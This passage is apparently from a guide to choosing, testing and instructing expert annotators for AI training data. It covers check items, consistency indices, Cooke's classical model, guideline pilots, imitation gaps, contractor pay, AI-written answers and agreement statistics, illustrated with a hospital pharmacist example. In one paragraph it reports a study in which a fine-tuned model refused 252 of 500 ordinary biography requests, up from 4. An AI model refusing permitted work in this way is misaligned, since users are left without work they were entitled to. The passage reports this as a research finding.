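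The two conditions apply most strictly to unaided intuition. A pharmacist who reads a dose from a published table can be right without ever having had feedback, if the table is right.

### Confidence, seniority and credentials

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for a test. According to Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality, so several weak clues that repeat the same thing can make an expert very sure. As a young officer assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt that he knew each candidate, and the feeling did not weaken when statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

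Seniority is weak evidence of skill because, as Larrick and Feiler report, performance levels off unless the work keeps presenting new challenges. They also cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at making diagnoses. Similarly, a pharmacist who has handled simple prescriptions for twenty years may have learned little about difficult ones.

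Credentials show that someone once met a standard, usually one for a whole profession rather than for the task at hand. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that, across 33 professional studies, fewer than a third of the experts gave statistically accurate estimates of their own uncertainty. This measures how well experts know the limits of their knowledge, so the rest may still have known their subjects well.

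Colleagues' opinions of an expert can be more useful if those colleagues have seen the results of the expert's work. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who say that a fire would have spread less under a different commander. Pharmacists who rarely see the outcomes of each other's work have less evidence for judging each other.

### Check items

A more direct method is to hide check items, tasks with known answers, among the ordinary tasks. Structured expert judgement, in which analysts ask specialists to estimate unknown quantities, has long used similar test questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise analysts to choose test questions that match the real ones in subject and format, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They also advise against questions that only test memory. For example, a question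 about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol would be a poor check item for pharmacists whose real tasks involve patients with several illnesses.

Hanea and Nane think the best test questions are about results in the expert's own field that will become known only after the test. The hospital group could use ward questions about drugs whose blood level the laboratory measures a few days later. The group could then work out from the measured level which doses would have kept that patient in the target range, and accept any of them. For other drugs, the answer key would have to follow the current guideline, and someone outside the panel should confirm the key. Hanea and Nane also recommend a dry run with one or two specialists, who then cannot take the test.

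The number of check items determines how well the test separates good experts from mediocre ones. Suppose the hospital group wants to keep pharmacists who are right 90% of the time and exclude those who are right 80% of the time. If it sets the pass mark at 85%, the binomial distribution gives these chances of passing:

| Check items | Pass mark | Chance that a 90% pharmacist passes | Chance that an 80% pharmacist passes |
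|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 41% |
| 40 | 34 | 90% | 29% |
| 100 | 85 | 96% | 13% |

A 20-item test is enough to catch someone who is often wrong, but it cannot reliably distinguish 80% accuracy from 90%. A pharmacist with an error rate of 14% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Scores for a single subject are even less precise, because a 40-item test covering four subjects has only ten items on each.

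To keep check items hidden, the hospital group should take them from the same wards as the real questions, give them the same layout and mix them in at random. Spreading them throughout the job also shows whether accuracy falls as people tire. Colleagues talk, so an item becomes less useful once several of them have seen it. The group can tell the pharmacists that the set contains check items without revealing which ones they are. This is fairer than secrecy and gives the pharmacists a reason to answer every question carefully.

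Check items can overstate experts' accuracy, because questions with a clear known answer tend to be easier than the rest. An answer key that covers only the dose also misses bad explanations and omitted warnings. The worst failure is a wrong key. If the key comes from the same outdated dosing table that most of the panel learned from, the test will mark the outdated answer correct and fail the few pharmacists who know the current rule.

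### Repeated items and the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

When nobody knows the right answer, the hospital group can still test a pharmacist by asking her the same question twice, some weeks apart and with incidental details changed. If the question has only one right answer and she gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. Her error rate on the repeated questions is therefore at least half the share on which her answers differ. If she changes her answer on 20% of them, at least 10% of her answers to them are wrong. Repeating questions doesn't detect mistakes she makes both times.

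Inconsistency can reduce experts' accuracy more than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula applied its clinician's own habits in the same way every time, without any knowledge that the clinician lacked.

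Consistency alone is easy to fake, since a pharmacist who calls every dose "safe" never contradicts herself. Weiss and Shanteau dealt with this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) by combining consistency with discrimination, which means responding differently to different cases. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is a ratio:

CWS = discrimination between different cases / inconsistency on the same case

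For numerical ratings, the numerator is usually the mean square between cases and the denominator the mean square between repeats of the same case, as in an analysis of variance. Suppose three pharmacists each rate the danger of three prescriptions twice, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Pharmacist | Prescription 1 | Prescription 2 | Prescription 3 | Mean square between cases | Mean square within cases | CWS |
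|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 17, 23 | 53, 47 | 77, 83 | 1,800 | 18 | 100 |
| Erratic | 5, 35 | 65, 35 | 65, 95 | 1,800 | 450 | 4 |
| Undecided | 47, 53 | 53, 47 | 47, 53 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The steady and erratic pharmacists give the same average ratings, but the erratic one's ratings vary far more between repeats. The undecided pharmacist is as consistent as the steady one but does not distinguish between the prescriptions.

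The index needs no answer key, which makes it attractive in fields such as medicine, where *Context Matters in Expert Performance* notes that a definitive test of a diagnosis may not exist. But a high score does not mean the answers are correct. A pharmacist who just as consistently rated the most dangerous prescriptions as the safest would also score 100.

Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which the index separated experts from non-experts. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. Either flying teaches little about judging weather risk, or the index did not detect what the pilots had learned. The hospital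 group could treat a low score as a warning, but should not accept someone as an expert on the basis of a high score.

### Cooke's classical model

Some ground truth consists of numerical estimates, such as the share of patients on a given dose who will suffer kidney damage. For these estimates, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model, which tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to the estimates of those who do well. The method does not apply directly to written answers.

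**Estimates.** For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She believes the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. For example, 48 experts were asked how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested for *Salmonella* in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200. A food-safety specialist probably wouldn't remember that figure, but should be able to give a sensible range.

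**Calibration score.** The three numbers create four intervals. If the expert's ranges are honest, 5% of true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The method measures the distance from these proportions as

D = 2M × Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where M is the number of questions, pₖ is the expected share in interval k and sₖ is the observed share. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has an observed share of 0.25 in each interval, so

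D = 40 × (2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45)) = 40 × 0.511 ≈ 20.4

The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The method obtains it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which here gives about 0.0001. The score falls slowly at first and then steeply:

| Counts in the four intervals | True values outside the 5–95% range | Calibration score |
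|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into small differences. In their ten-question example, two experts give the same answers except for four medians. One expert's four medians happen to equal the true values, and because of how the method counts such ties, that expert scores 0.39 while the other scores 0.83.

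**Information score.** An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. For each question, it compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over the whole plausible range:

I = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the plausible range that lies in interval k. For a percentage between 0 and 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score about 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15, so halving the expert's range here roughly doubles the score. The expert's information score is the average of these scores over all questions.

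**Weights.** The method multiplies the two scores and gives a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. It can choose the cutoff that makes the combined panel score best. With a cutoff of 0.05, three imaginary pharmacists might receive these weights:

| Pharmacist | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 81% |
| B | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 19% |
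| C | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Pharmacist C gives the narrowest ranges and sounds the most certain, but the true values fall outside them too often. Finally, the method uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

Even with equal weights, averaging experts' whole distributions tends to give a more accurate estimate than averaging their medians. In the *Salmonella* question, the experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true 200. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared the two approaches on about 570 questions in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). The typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from averaging distributions with equal weights. It is therefore worth asking experts for a range even if the hospital group only wants a single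 number.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights nearly always do well on the questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights on such questions in 32 of 33 studies. A fairer test is out of sample, on questions that played no part in setting the weights. Analysts can rarely observe the quantities they hired a panel to estimate, so they split the test questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to evaluate them.

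Early results conflicted. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. These researchers tested the weights by removing one question at a time, a method that Colson and Cooke consider unfair to performance weights.

They illustrate the problem with two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and one who gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail from the data gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The test then penalises the method for giving the removed tail a low probability.

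Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, then averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights scoring higher in at least 26 studies would be 0.001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

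The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. Out of sample, they had a mean calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither figure is bad, but someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might prefer equal weights. Performance weights roughly doubled the product of the two scores when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but raised it by only about 20% when that expert's score was lower.

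Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which should leave the spread of scores unchanged if no expert is better than another. The original panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain, so some experts are consistently better at this kind of estimate.

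Cooke helped write both comparisons of his own method, and they use the same product to pick the winner as the method uses to set its weights. The method also did better on a different measure. In an analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of out-of-sample predictions, although many of these came from overlapping splits of the same data.

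In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Bolger and Rowe questioned the value of weighting experts' judgments, and in the title of their follow-up they called for experimental evidence to settle the question. Cooke objected, in a 2015 reply with the same title as their first paper, that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Hanea and Nane concede, however, that nobody has been able to confirm that better scores lead to different decisions.

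For numerical estimates, the evidence favours performance weights if the panel has answered enough test questions and includes at least one well-calibrated expert. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 questions, based on experience. A panel without a well-calibrated expert has less to gain from performance weights, and equal weights don't require test questions.

### Few highly tested experts or many varied ones

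Testing takes about the same amount of work for each person, however many answers they go on to write. With 40 check items each, four pharmacists would write 160 extra answers, 12 would write 480, and 50 would write 2,000, as many as the whole training set. But if only four pharmacists wrote the training set, each would supply 500 answers, and one person's bad habit would affect a quarter of the data.

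The choice also depends on how many people answer each question. If each question gets one answer, the share of wrong answers is the writers' average error rate, weighted by how many answers each writes. On 2,000 questions, replacing pharmacists who are right 80% of the time with ones who are right 95% of the time would cut the expected number of wrong answers from 400 to 100. A majority vote among five independent pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 94% of the time. That nearly matches a single pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, but costs five times as much.

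Strict selection has worked in forecasting. Tetlock's group picked a small number of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 volunteers by their results, and won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The questions were about current events, so feedback came much sooner than in long-range political forecasting. Other fields may have no such elite, and a study of intensive-care doctors found no single best expert.

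A strict test can also make a panel too uniform. People who pass may have trained in the same place or learned from the same sources as whoever wrote the answer key, which makes shared errors more likely. The hospital group would do better to set a minimum score that excludes clearly weak candidates, then choose people with different training and specialities from the rest. Each pharmacist could answer mostly the kinds of question she scored well on. A colleague from another hospital could answer a sample of the same questions to reveal habits specific to one hospital.

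## Writing the instructions and recording the demonstrations

Twelve capable pharmacists will write inconsistent answers if they understand the task differently. The hospital group therefore needs a written guideline that defines a good answer, sets the conventions and gives examples. The group also has to decide what to record besides the answers, because a dose alone does not show how the pharmacist chose it or what she knew about the patient.

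### How an unstated convention looks like an error

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is 160 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and has 1.2 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, in her blood. Pharmacists often estimate a woman's kidney function with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

clearance (mL/min) = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The result is 55 mL/min with her actual weight and 36 mL/min with her ideal body weight, which is about 52 kg according to another formula based on height and sex. If the dosing table gives 500 mg for a clearance above 50 and 250 mg for anything lower, a pharmacist whose hospital uses actual weight will write 500 mg, and one whose hospital uses ideal weight will write 250 mg. Both have correctly applied their hospitals' policies, but a reviewer comparing the answers will think one of them made a mistake.

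If the choice of weight changes the dose in 15% of the questions, these two pharmacists will disagree on those questions even if neither makes a mistake. A model trained on both sets of answers will sometimes give one dose and sometimes the other for the same patient. Adding a sentence to the guideline that specifies which weight to use would help, whereas stricter testing of the pharmacists would not. If the hospitals want to keep their separate policies, each question has to include the policy that applies.

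### From draft to final version

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built a language model for legal, tax and news work. An appendix sets out the company's workflow for having experts label the examples it uses to check automated graders. Most of the steps also suit written demonstrations.

They first screen the draft guideline for known types of flaw. They cite Ruan and colleagues, who found at least one flaw in 77% of the human-evaluation guidelines they examined from major language-technology conferences. The flaws included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing edge cases and unwarranted assumptions about what annotators already know. The body-weight problem is an example of the last of these. At Thomson Reuters, a language model writes a first draft, a person revises it against the list of flaws, and a language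 model then checks the revised version for any that remain. The human review matters most for ethical oversights and unconscious bias, which the team does not trust a model to catch alone.

The next step is a pilot, or calibration round, in which several experts label the same batch alone, then meet to compare results and update the guideline. If they talked first, they might settle on one person's reading of the guideline without noticing that it allowed another. A neutral expert, appointed in advance, resolves any deadlock so that the decision does not go to whoever argues longest. Chen, Parker and colleagues call skipping this round the most common cause of low agreement, although they base this on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

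They also deliberately fill the pilot batch with varied and difficult cases. If a convention matters in 2% of questions, a random batch of 40 has only a 55% chance of including any of them. The hospital group should include very heavy patients, newborns, people on dialysis and questions with missing details, and have pharmacists from different hospitals answer all of them.

In the discussion, the pharmacists need to find out why they disagreed. If someone misread a number, she can just correct her answer. If two people followed different rules, the guideline needs a new line. If the question lacks the information needed to decide, a vote would produce false certainty. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of AI content moderation, annotators use the pilot to agree on criteria but don't force agreement on ambiguous cases. They flag any case they could label only by making unsupported assumptions.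 Likewise, the pharmacists' guideline should require them to ask for a missing weight instead of assuming one.

One pilot round may not be enough. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, repeated its pilot until agreement was stable. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) recommends repeating the pilot until disagreement falls to an acceptable level, and treats it as a test of the guideline rather than a source of usable data. The hospital group should leave its pilot answers out of the training set, since the pharmacists wrote them under rules that later changed. It should also leave them out of its agreement figures, because people who have just discussed a question will agree on it more than they would on a new one.

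The people who attended the discussions may understand rules that were never written down. To test for this, the *ShiJianBench* team brought in two annotators who had not helped to write the guideline. The newcomers' agreement (kappa) was 0.9 and 0.78 on the two qualities they scored, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. This is encouraging, but the newcomers labelled only 30 items, and two people can agree while both misread a rule.

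The hospital group can then freeze the guideline, give it a version number and start collecting demonstrations. Unforeseen cases will still turn up. If one requires a new rule, the group should issue a new version and re-examine the earlier answers that the rule affects.

### Steps that experts leave out

Developers often ask experts to explain their answers so that a model can learn the reasoning as well as the result. But people who have done a task for years do much of it automatically and have trouble describing it. Psychologists use cognitive task analysis to recover the steps that experts leave out. An analyst goes through the task with the expert in a series of structured interviews and asks what she noticed, what she decided and why.

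In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons, listed 26 essential steps and 14 decisions, and checked how many each surgeon had described while teaching.

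| Surgeon | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

In one study, three experts known as outstanding teachers each left out more than half of the decisions when explaining a procedure. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later study of an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the neck, found that three experts omitted an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when an interviewer prompted them.

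These are small studies of surgery, and a pharmacist who can reread her answer before submitting it may omit less. But the researchers could count a step as omitted only if at least one expert had mentioned it in an interview, so the true omission rates may be higher.

The interviews are also slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours for a single procedure. The hospital group could not do this for 2,000 answers, but it could interview two or three pharmacists about each common type of question and turn the results into prompts in the guideline, such as "What would have changed this dose?" *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which instruction that used the method had a large effect on human learners, of about 0.87 standard deviations. It is unclear whether a model would gain as much.

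Labels omit even more than explanations do. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguished "know-what" from "know-how" to explain why the five hospital tools performed disappointingly in trial use. The labels recorded know-what, the expert's final verdict. In practice, clinicians handled uncertain cases through know-how, their ways of investigating and reaching a diagnosis, and the tools had learned none of it. An observational study in one organisation cannot prove that this gap caused the poor results, but the distinction explains how a tool can match experts' labels and still be of little use to them.

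### When the expert and the model have different information

The pharmacist who gets a patient's weight by telephone and leaves it out of her answer teaches the model to guess. Suppose many questions look alike without the weight, and the right dose is 250 mg in 70% of them and 500 mg in the rest. The model does best in training by giving 250 mg a probability of 0.7. At a temperature near 0, it will then always answer 250 mg, in the confident style of a pharmacist who knew the weight, and be wrong 30% of the time.

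Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, call this kind of shortfall an irreducible imitation gap, because more data cannot close it. They give a condition under which it disappears:

P(action | what the learner sees, what the expert sees) = P(action | what the learner sees)

In other words, once we know what the learner sees, the expert's extra information must make no difference to her action. In one of their simulations, the teacher sees every square around it and walks straight to the goal. The learner sees only the three squares in front of it and needs to turn to look around, which the teacher never demonstrates because it doesn't have to. Similarly, a pharmacist who already has the weight never shows the model how to ask for it. Mammadov and colleagues restrict the teacher to information the learner can also recover. The hospital group could do the same by showing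 pharmacists only the text the model will receive and having them write a request for the weight when they need it. Or it could add the weight to the question, provided the model will also get it in real use.

A model can also learn to rely on a false cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian ahead, which turns on a light on the dashboard. A model whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless on the road, because the light is a result of braking and not its cause.

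To test the effect of showing a policy the expert's previous action, de Haan and colleagues trained policies for simple control tasks and Atari games with and without it. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous one is a good predictor of the next. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, such a policy was more accurate at predicting expert moves outside its training data but played worse.

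The paper also reproduces another group's results from a realistic driving game. Two policies had the same design, but one also received the car's past positions. That policy predicted recorded driving better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4 and needed 2.9 human interventions instead of 1.3. The collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues treat these results as strong evidence of causal confusion, although the driving experiment did not isolate the cause.

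A test on held-out expert data will not expose a false cue, because the cue is present there too. If ward staff add "dose reduced" to a patient's notes after the pharmacist replies, and the notes end up in the training questions, the model may learn to reduce doses only when it sees that phrase. It would then score well on held-out questions but fail on new ones, where nobody has added the phrase yet. The hospital group should therefore remove from the questions everything that staff entered after the pharmacist's decision.

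Later research has found more cases but no general solution. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot that learns to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl may use the bowl to find the cup. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Most known cases have needed their own fix. A more general method, asking the expert about situations that the model itself gets into, is expensive. Some researchers dispute this explanation of the failures and attribute them to the unfamiliar situations that a model's own errors create.

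Guo and colleagues wanted a small network to learn corrections to a robot's planned movements from a human operator. When the network received the plan as an input, it could cancel the plan, and then had to learn the operator's whole movement from a handful of examples. They solved this by removing that input. Two hours of human data then raised the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

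It can even help to hide from the expert some information that the model will have. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people steer a robot arm to insert pegs into matching holes. For some demonstrations, they masked the shape of the hole on the operator's screen but kept it in the recorded images. The operators had to find the fit by trial and error, and the robot learned to do the same. After training on two shapes, the robot succeeded on two new ones 100% and 96% of the time with masked demonstrations, compared with 20% and 17% with unmasked ones. Obscuring the view too heavily made both the operators and the robot fail. The method suits tasks in which an expert can discover the missing information by acting. It would not suit a pharmacist who cannot see a patient's kidney function, because the pharmacist can only ask for it.

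Experts also know facts that the model does not. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on such facts teaches a model to make plausible claims beyond its knowledge. They took 3,468 training examples, removed the claims that a small Qwen model could not consistently recall, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. When they asked it for biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims supported by the evidence rose from 36% to 56%. But it refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and made only half as many supported claims. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), training on unknown facts can also make a model forget facts it knew.

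The hospital group should include the relevant page of the dosing reference in each question, both in training and in use, so that the model learns to read the dose from the page. The group can hardly delete a correct dose just because the model can't produce it without the reference.

### Pay, time and training

The people who write expert data are often contractors. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day to produce training data for AI companies. How a company pays and manages these contractors affects how carefully they can work.

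Paying per item rewards haste. If the hospital group pays $20 per answer, a pharmacist who spends 20 minutes on each, including 8 minutes checking the current guideline, earns $60 an hour. If she skips the check, she earns $100 an hour. The group could instead pay by the hour and base its time estimates on how long careful answers took in the pilot.

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Among workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% received pay for time spent waiting for tasks. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation criteria, which leave people to guess what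 reviewers want.

Both organisations campaign on these issues, and the survey measured workers' opinions rather than their error rates. Most respondents were probably not specialists like the pharmacists. Even so, someone with too little time or training for a task is likely to make more mistakes, whatever her qualifications. The hospital group should pay for the time pharmacists spend learning the guideline, tell them how reviewers will judge their answers, and let them decline a question without losing money.

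### Answers that AI wrote

Contractors in a hurry may have a chatbot write their answers. The hospital group would then be training its model on the chatbot's mistakes, recorded as a pharmacist's work. If several pharmacists used the same chatbot, their mistakes would no longer be independent, and agreement between them would be weak evidence that an answer was correct.

The best recent measurements of AI use come from online surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the same five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Earlier studies they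 cite estimated the rate at 33–46% for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk, and found that 34% of participants in another online survey admitted using AI.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey itself.

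None of these figures measures the rate among specialists under contract. A pharmacist whom the hospital group knows by name has more to lose by cheating than an anonymous survey-taker, but also has more reason to cheat on a 20-minute answer than on a short survey question. The tenfold gap between the two platforms suggests that how people are recruited matters a great deal.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI, including the people whose pasting looked suspicious. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and their method would miss anyone who retyped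 a chatbot's answer.

Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many honest people's answers. Suppose AI wrote 200 of the 2,000 answers, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 160 AI-written answers and 90 honest ones, so more than a third of the flagged answers would be honest. Pharmacists also have good reasons to paste text, for instance from a dosing reference.

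Blocking copy and paste has drawbacks too. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. The hospital group could instead state which tools it allows, promise not to penalize pharmacists for disclosing what they used, and ask each pharmacist to talk through a few randomly chosen answers. A pharmacist who worked out a dose herself should be able to explain it, although one who carefully read a chatbot's answer might also be able to.

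### What to record with each answer

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a standard description of a data set that includes whether experts, non-experts or an AI model did the annotation, and whether they had instructions, rubrics and examples. This is useful for the set as a whole, but finding and fixing individual errors takes a record for each answer. For the patient in the body-weight example, the record might look like this:

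| Field | Example entry | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Pharmacist 7 | Finding all the answers of someone with a bad habit |
| Guideline version | 1.2 | Finding answers that a later rule change affects |
| Information seen | Question text; weight of 80 kg, by telephone from the ward | Spotting answers that the model could not reach from its input |
| Tools used | 2026 dosing table; no AI | Tracing shared errors to a source; separating AI-assisted answers |
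| Time | 14 minutes | Spotting rushed answers and unrealistic time limits |
| Confidence | 80% | Choosing answers for a second opinion |
| Reasons | Clearance of 36 mL/min by ideal weight, below the cutoff of 50 | Checking the steps as well as the dose |

Software can fill in the author, version and time, and the same records can help meet legal documentation duties. The confidence figure is more useful for ranking one pharmacist's answers than for comparing pharmacists, since some are more overconfident than others. Pharmacists should enter their reasons while they work, with the guideline's prompts in front of them, because reasons entered a month later will be partly reconstructed.

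## Measuring agreement and settling disagreement between experts

Most of the hospital group's dosing questions have no answer key, but the group can have two pharmacists judge the same material and see where they differ. Suppose two of them each examine 300 of the written answers and accept or reject every one:

| | Second pharmacist accepts | Second pharmacist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
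| First pharmacist accepts | 240 | 25 | 265 |
| First pharmacist rejects | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 260 | 40 | 300 |

The group then has to work out how good this agreement is, what caused the 45 splits, and which verdict to record for each.

### Three agreement statistics

The pharmacists gave the same verdict on 255 of the 300 answers, so their raw agreement is 85%. But two people who accept nearly everything will often agree even if neither reads the answers. If the verdicts of these two had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on 78.1% of the answers:

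chance agreement = (265/300 × 260/300) + (35/300 × 40/300) ≈ 0.781

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.850 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

Cohen's kappa applies when the same two people judge every item. A weighted version suits ordered scales, such as grades of disease, because it counts a two-grade disagreement as worse than a one-grade disagreement.

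Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups in which every item gets the same number of verdicts, though not necessarily from the same people. It would suit the hospital group if three of the 12 pharmacists judged each answer in rotation. The calculation starts with the share of pairs of judges who agree on each item, which is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. These shares are averaged, then corrected for the agreement expected by chance, given how common each verdict is overall. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three AI models sort grading criteria into types. Observed agreement was 0.80 and chance agreement 0.65, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.43.

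Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges and with missing verdicts. It also handles numerical verdicts, usually by squaring the difference, so that a disagreement between 250 mg and 750 mg counts four times as much as one between 250 mg and 500 mg. For unordered categories with no missing verdicts, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction, as *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out. On the 300 answers, all three statistics are between 0.314 and 0.316.

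Standard agreement statistics cannot compare free text directly. If several pharmacists write answers to the same question, the group has to reduce each answer to something comparable, such as the dose, before it can calculate agreement.

### Rare verdicts and missed errors

Kappa depends heavily on how rare rejections are, so a kappa of 0.31 isn't necessarily poor. If two pharmacists each judge 95% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes, they agree on 90.5% of answers, however many are bad. When half the answers are bad, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. When only 5% are bad, chance agreement is 83% and kappa falls to 0.45, even though the pharmacists are equally accurate in both cases.

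The lower figure is still informative. When only 5% of answers are bad, half of each pharmacist's rejections are mistakes, because good answers are so common that the few she wrongly rejects equal the number of bad answers she catches. It therefore helps to report agreement on acceptances and rejections separately. In the hospital group's table, the two pharmacists issued 525 acceptances between them, of which 480 (91%) matched the other pharmacist's verdict. Only 30 of their 75 rejections (40%) matched.

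Annotators can also reach high agreement by missing the same errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of the sections, mostly because neither marked an error, but alpha was about 0.15. Medical experts then adjudicated sections on which annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Measured against the resulting labels, a typical annotator had caught only 21% of the errors.

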